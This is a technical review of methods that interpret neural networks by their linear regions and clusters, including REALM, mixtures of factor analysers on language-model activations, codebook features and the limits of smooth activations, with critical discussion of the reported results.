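In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat border. If there are m units and n input features, and the borders are in general position, the number of cells is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from m. Eight units and two features give 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 cells. With 256 units and eight features, the number is about 420 trillion.

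Deeper networks can have far more cells because the borders of later units bend, but in practice they usually don't have that many. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, under mild conditions on random weights, the average number of cells per unit of volume is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!, where N is the total number of units, T is a constant, and depth doesn't appear. When they trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the cells in flat two-dimensional slices of the input space, the count began near N²/2 and changed little during training. For three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800 cells, although 60 units have 2⁶⁰ possible patterns. They explain that to create many more cells, a unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly across the input space, which requires large or finely coordinated weights.

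This limit is reassuring only when there are few features, since Nⁿ/n! is still enormous for a network with dozens of units and eight features. What matters to a reader is how many inputs share a cell. Barua and colleagues counted the cells that training inputs occupied in three very small networks:

| Data | 8 units | 8 + 4 units | 16 + 8 + 4 units | Test inputs in the largest cell of the deepest network |
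|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 12 | 17 | 35 | 26.7% |
| Wheat seeds | 26 | 33 | 52 | 16.7% |
| Phone motion | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 3.8% |
| Diabetes survey | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 5.4% |
| Spam emails | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 4.4% |

The deepest spam network has only 28 hidden units, yet it divides the training emails among so many cells that each holds fewer than two on average. The test emails occupied 507 cells, and 235 of these contained no training email. Re3 can still explain an email in a new cell because it works from the weights, but a list of regions made from the training data would not include that cell. For networks that read the pixels of handwritten digits, Barua and colleagues found 9,921 to 9,996 cells, nearly one per image.

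Changing the training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Picchiotti and Gori's logical task, penalising activity reduced the number of patterns from eight to three. But Barua and colleagues found that such penalties had inconsistent effects, and that weight decay sometimes increased the number of cells. They suggest penalising the variety of activation patterns directly.

Another option is to organise the cells into a decision tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) converts a network into a tree that makes exactly the same predictions. Each branch depends on a combination of features, which makes the tree hard to read, so the method also calculates how important each feature is in a chosen part of the input space. The conversion can still become too large for more complex networks and image tasks.

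### REALM: merging the cells of a simpler network

Cheng and colleagues designed REALM to merge cells with similar patterns into a small number of regions:

1. Train a deep ReLU network, called the teacher.
2. Train a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate the teacher.
3. Cluster the student's activation patterns into K regions.
4. Fit a linear model in each region.
5. Train a linear gate to predict the region from the input features.

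For tasks that predict a quantity, the student minimizes

0.7(s − t)² + 0.3(s − y)²,

where s is the student's output, t the teacher's and y the true value. The best output for a given input is therefore 0.7t + 0.3y. If the teacher predicts 100 bicycle rentals and the true number is 200, the student learns to aim for 130, so even at this stage REALM partly follows the data instead of the teacher.

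Cheng and colleagues use a one-layer student because it should have fewer cells and shorter patterns than a deep network, which makes clustering more reliable. The difference is modest for the tabular data, where the teacher has layers of 256 and 64 units and the student has one layer of 256. If the number of cells grows like Nⁿ/n!, where N is the number of hidden units and n the number of features, the student for a dataset with eight features has about a sixth as many cells as the teacher. That is still hundreds of trillions, so most of the simplification must come from the clustering.

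Each region has a centroid μₖ with one entry per unit, and REALM measures an input's distance to it as

Dₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ [1 + (ω − 1)sⱼ](sⱼ − μₖⱼ)²,

where m is the number of units and sⱼ is 1 if unit j is on and 0 if it is off. A mismatch counts ω times as much when the unit is on for the input. Cheng and colleagues set ω to 10 for the bicycle data and 2 elsewhere. The input then gets a weight for each region,

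πₖ = exp(−βDₖ) / Σᵢ exp(−βDᵢ).

This is the same softmax as in SEE-Net, with β in place of 1/τ, so a larger β gives the nearest region more of the weight. REALM starts β at 1 and raises it during clustering, so that inputs can move freely between regions at first and nearly every input ends up with one dominant region.

Clustering patterns instead of activations fixes some of the earlier failures. The inputs −1, 1, 9 and 10 have the patterns (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0), so the first input correctly gets its own region. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten no longer affects the clustering, because the unit still switches at the same place. But units that later layers ignore can still distort the clustering. If we add three copies of the useless unit ρ(x₂) to the eight-point network, the sum of squared distances between patterns and centroids is 6 for the split by the sign of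 x₁ and 4 for the split by x₂, so minimising this sum again gives the wrong split.

The final prediction averages the local models' predictions, weighted by πₖ. Cheng and colleagues fit these models to the true labels. If a region in a tabular dataset has fewer than 50 or 100 inputs, depending on the dataset, they add artificial inputs and label them with the teacher. The numerical features of these inputs vary around the region's mean with only 5% of the region's spread. In an ordinary least-squares fit, an artificial input would therefore count about 1/400 as much as a typical real one towards a slope, so it mostly helps set the local model's value at the region's mean.

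### Recovering five known regions

Cheng and colleagues first tested REALM on 2,000 points in a square. A smaller square in the middle followed one linear rule, and each of the four regions around it followed its own, so the surface looked like a bowl. They set REALM, MLM and SEE-Net to find five regions. REALM's borders were the closest to the true ones. MLM missed most of the middle and right-hand regions, and SEE-Net's borders cut across the true ones.

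This is a fair test of whether clustering can recover different linear rules, but Cheng and colleagues used a single random dataset, supplied the correct number of regions, and compared the borders by eye. A ReLU network can't reproduce the data exactly because it is continuous, while the surface jumps by up to 1 at the edge of the middle square. The network must put a steep ramp there, which adds cells that follow none of the five rules.

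### Accuracy on real data

The table shows average test results over five runs. XGBoost is a widely used boosted tree model. REALM used 50 regions for bicycle rentals, 150 for Californian house prices and 30 for forest cover, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land.

| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | House prices (error) | Forest cover (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
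| MLM, fine groups | 875.5 | 0.651 | 0.816 |
| MLM, regions | 823.2 | 0.682 | not reported |
| SEE-Net, final model | 263.0 | 3.893 | 0.924 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| Student | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Teacher | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| XGBoost | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |

REALM did better than the other methods with local linear models on all three datasets. But the MLM results on the bicycle data need caution, because Seo and colleagues reported MLM errors of 60.9 and 66.7 on the same data, less than a tenth of the errors here. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to instability in their set-up, where MLM's error had a standard deviation of more than 350 between runs. SEE-Net's error on house prices also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.9.

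The networks also differed, with an error on the bicycle data of 89.5 for the teacher and 47.6 for the network that Seo and colleagues used. It is fairer to compare how much of the gap between a linear model and the network each method closes. REALM closed about 54% of it on bicycle rentals and 70% on house prices, compared with 79% and 68% for MLM's regions in the original tests. This comparison is rough because the linear baselines for the bicycle data differed, but it gives no clear reason to think that REALM is more accurate than a well-functioning MLM.

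Like MLM's, REALM's local models show that a house's age can raise the predicted price in one region (coefficient 0.74) and lower it in another (−0.33). But with 150 regions and eight features, the local models have 1,350 coefficients and constants in total, and the largest region's model used all eight features in every run.

On images, the student first converts the pixels into features with a convolutional layer, and the local models and the gate are linear in those features. REALM nearly matched the teacher on handwritten digits and outperformed SEE-Net's final model on all three image datasets. The regions often correspond to visible differences, though not necessarily to separate rules. For example, one region of the digit data contains strongly slanted 1s and another contains thin upright 1s. In CIFAR-10, some regions separate close-ups of dogs' faces from full-body shots, and one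 contains both white dogs on blue backgrounds and bluish lorries.

### What the ablations establish

In one ablation, Cheng and colleagues replaced each local linear model with a constant, either the average outcome in the region or the share of each class there. Performance fell on all six datasets, so the linear models improve performance beyond what the regions achieve alone.

In a second ablation, the linear gate assigned the inputs and the local models were refitted. The largest loss in performance was 1.6%, on the flower photographs, and the errors on bicycle rentals and house prices fell slightly. With this change, the whole model is two layers of linear formulas, which makes it easier to read.

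On house prices, the gate reproduced the original regions poorly, with an AUC of 0.738, where 0.5 would be guessing. For the largest region, it used an average of only 1.4 of the eight features. If regions that match the student's patterns this loosely give equally accurate predictions, the accuracy on this dataset is not evidence that the original regions captured the network's structure.

A baseline that runs k-means on the raw inputs to form the same number of regions would test this directly, but neither the main experiments nor the supplement includes one. Without it, we can't tell how much of REALM's gain comes from activation patterns and how much would come from any sensible partition into 150 regions.

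### The cost of more regions

More regions let the local models follow a curved function more closely, but each has less data, and inputs are more likely to switch regions after a small change. Cheng and colleagues analyse the second effect in a simplified setting where a linear gate gives each region a score and the highest score wins. If random noise of size σ disturbs every feature, the chance of switching is at most

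exp(−½ [M/(2σB) − √(2 log(K − 1))]²),

where M is the winning region's lead over the runner-up and B limits the size of the gate's coefficients. When the bracket is negative, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. If M/(2σB) is 5, the bound is about 0.4% for 5 regions and 19% for 150. This calculation keeps the lead M fixed, although in practice it would probably change with K.

The experiments partly fit this picture. The error on bicycle rentals was lowest with 10 regions, at 134.7, and rose as more were added. On CIFAR-10, performance fell steadily as the number of regions increased. On house prices and forest cover, performance kept improving up to 200 regions, the largest number tried. On handwritten digits, the number of regions made almost no difference. Cheng and colleagues chose 150 regions for house prices because adding another 50 improved performance only slightly. Both choices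 of K were based on accuracy, so neither shows how many regions would describe the teacher best.

### How closely REALM follows the original network

REALM's regions are unions of the student's cells, which may differ from the teacher's. The student and the teacher have similar errors, but Cheng and colleagues don't report how often their predictions agree. Even two networks with identical outputs can have different cells. For example, we can add two copies of the unit ρ(x − 1) to the absolute-value network, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The copies cancel, so the output is still |x|, but there is now an extra border at x = 1.

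Merging cells adds a second approximation. For a student with one output, the slope at an input x is

∇f(x) = Σⱼ sⱼaⱼwⱼ,

where wⱼ holds unit j's incoming weights and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. If two inputs have patterns that differ only in unit j, their slopes differ by exactly aⱼwⱼ. This may be a large vector for one unit and a negligible one for another, but REALM's distance doesn't distinguish between them. Weighting each unit by the length of aⱼwⱼ would bring the distance closer to what matters for a linear local model. Clustering the slopes themselves, as Sattelberg and colleagues did, would go further. Cheng and colleagues support their claim that the student is nearly affine within each region by pointing to REALM's accuracy, which doesn't test it.

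The third departure is that the local models are trained mainly on true labels. Cheng and colleagues don't report fidelity, meaning how closely REALM's predictions match the teacher's, but the errors they report limit how high it could be. On the bicycle data, REALM's error is 52.8 higher than the teacher's, so the root-mean-square difference between their predictions must be at least 52.8. REALM is therefore better evidence that activation patterns can help build a readable predictor than that its regions explain the teacher. As with MLM, refitting the local models to the teacher's outputs could test the regions as explanations.

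### Giving each region its own directions

Another approach keeps the hidden activations and describes the shape of each cluster more fully. A centroid records only where a cluster is, and k-means tends to cut long, thin groups in half. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which models an activation h in region k as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

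Here μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which its members vary, z gives the activation's position along each one, and ε is noise. Variation along these directions lowers an activation's likelihood only slightly, so a region can stretch along a thin strip without absorbing the strip next to it. MFA is a version of MLM's Gaussian mixture with fewer parameters. For a layer of 4,096 units, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries per region, while ten directions need only about 41,000 numbers.

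Shafran and colleagues start with k-means centroids, then use gradient descent to adjust the centroids and directions together to make the observed activations highly probable under their model. They trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on activations from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each activation belongs to one token in its context, so a region is a group of tokens, not whole texts.

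One region covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centroid makes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely, while moving it along the region's individual directions favours fantasy, television or detective stories. Broader concepts often span several regions. Shafran and colleagues checked 670 regions and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

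The most relevant experiment tests whether the region alone carries the information that the language model uses. Shafran and colleagues selected the parts of the MFA description that best matched a known variable, changed them, and measured how reliably the model's answer changed as expected. Using both centroids and directions, Gemma scored 86% for the continent a place belongs to and 80% for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Using centroids alone, it scored 86% and 39% respectively. A cluster number would thus have been enough for the continent but would have lost much of the information about the answer's position.

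The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, which describes every activation as a sum of a few directions from one large shared list. On the same two tests, sparse autoencoders scored 72% and 65%. DAS, a method that learns directions from labelled examples, scored 84% and 92%. In most settings, MFA's centroids also steered the models' text towards a topic better than sparse autoencoders did, although asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than either.

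Shafran and colleagues report that 96% of MFA's description was interpretable, measured by the size of its parts, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. The figures aren't directly comparable. For MFA's local part, people judged whether an activation's nearest neighbours shared a concept, while a language model judged whether a written description of each sparse autoencoder feature fitted the context. Such scores also need a control, because *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on random, untrained language models score almost as high for interpretability as those trained on real ones.

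MFA fits the distribution of the activations without using the model's outputs. It can therefore still give more weight to high-variance differences in the activations than to those that affect the output, and its regions have no local models that predict the output. The tests that change activations are valuable because they check the link between regions and behaviour, which the fitting does not use.

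### Training a network to use discrete codes

The loss of information within clusters would disappear if the network could use only the clusters. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) come close to this by inserting a list of vectors, called codes, into the layers of a trained language model. At each chosen point, the model replaces an activation with the sum of the k codes most similar to it by cosine similarity. With k = 1, this works like replacing an activation with its nearest centroid.

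They then continue to train the whole model on

L = L_LM + ‖C(h) − h‖²,

where L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token and C(h) is the sum of codes that replaces the activation h. The second term, averaged over the entries, keeps the codes close to the activations. Choosing the nearest codes is a discrete step, so each update changes only the codes that the model used. When Tamkin and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only the codes, performance was much worse, which suggests that the model has to reorganise its activations to fit them.

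The first test used sequences from a machine with 100 states, each leading to ten others. In the model with one code per layer component, many codes stood for a single state. These codes identified states with an average precision of 97%, against 71% for the best individual neurons. Replacing the codes in several layers with those of another state made the model's predictions almost match that state's, which shows that the later calculation relies on the codes.

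However, the model with the clearest codes had lost much of its ability to follow the machine's rules. It predicted the next token almost as well as the original, with an accuracy of 45.3% instead of 46.4%, but only 64% of the moves it generated between states were valid, down from 97%. Allowing 128 codes at a time raised this to 96%, but a combination of 128 codes is much harder to read than one.

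On Wikipedia text, the accuracy of a model with 410 million parameters fell from 50.5% without codes to 46.7% with eight codes per attention head, which is about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Activating the codes for football raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%. The codes covered only the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, so the rest of the model could still pass on information missing from the codes. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* closes one such gap by making a sparse code the only input to each layer's MLP, the block that processes each token separately.

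Retraining also means that the codes describe the new model, so an auditor who needs to understand the original would have to check how closely the two models agree. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) avoids this by leaving the language model frozen and training a separate encoder, a codebook and a decoder that reconstructs the original activations. This makes it more like an adjustable form of clustering than a change to the network.

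Discrete codes aren't automatically meaningful. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) finds that 60% to 76% of the tokens assigned to a code come from texts with the same label, which is better than chance but far from a clean separation. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) studied codes in a system that learns to act in a simulated environment. They found that the codes were inconsistent and did little to separate concepts, and that nothing guaranteed a unique code for each concept.

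### Networks without exact cells

Exact cells exist only if the network is made of linear pieces, and most modern language models are not. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that early models such as BERT and GPT-2 used a smooth function called GELU, and that SwiGLU is now common. SwiGLU builds on another smooth function, swish:

swish(t) = t × sigmoid(βt), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

ReLU multiplies t by 0 or 1, while swish multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1, that number is 0.52 at t = 0.1 and 0.88 at t = 2. As β grows, swish approaches ReLU.

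Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, interpret this as a change from hard to soft clustering. A ReLU unit with weights w and a constant of −‖w‖²/2 is on when w·x > ‖w‖²/2, which is the same condition as ‖x − w‖² < ‖x‖². It therefore assigns x to the nearer of two centroids, w and the origin, as k-means would. For other constants, the two clusters have unequal shares, as in a Gaussian mixture. The sigmoid in swish gives the probability that x belongs to the "on" cluster. A smooth network replaces the list of zeros and ones with a list of these probabilities, which we could cluster in the same way. However, inputs with similar lists no longer share an exact local model.

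SwiGLU is further from being piecewise linear because it multiplies swish(w·x) by a second linear function of x. Even if we replaced swish with ReLU, an active unit would output the product of two linear functions, which is quadratic.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a linear formula can reproduce a language model's output at a single input. The method freezes every nonlinear factor at its value for that input, then multiplies the remaining linear steps together. In models from several families, the result matched the output with a relative error of about one in a million. Despite the paper's title, Golden states that the match doesn't extend to nearby inputs.

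Grouping inputs by their frozen formulas could produce regions where the formulas give each output exactly but incorrectly predict how it changes with the input. For example, swish has a value of 1.76 at t = 2. Freezing the sigmoid there gives the line 0.88t, which passes through that point but has a slope of 0.88, while swish's true slope is 1.09. At t = 3, the frozen line gives 2.64 and the tangent line gives 2.85, while swish gives 2.86. The tangent is therefore the better local model, even though it needs a constant term.

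A smooth function can also be approximated with linear pieces, but Monke and colleagues point out that this may greatly increase the number of cells, which was already the main obstacle. REALM could avoid the problem differently, because only its student needs ReLU units and the teacher only supplies outputs. The student's cells would then divide up a smooth function conveniently, but their borders need not correspond to anything inside the teacher.
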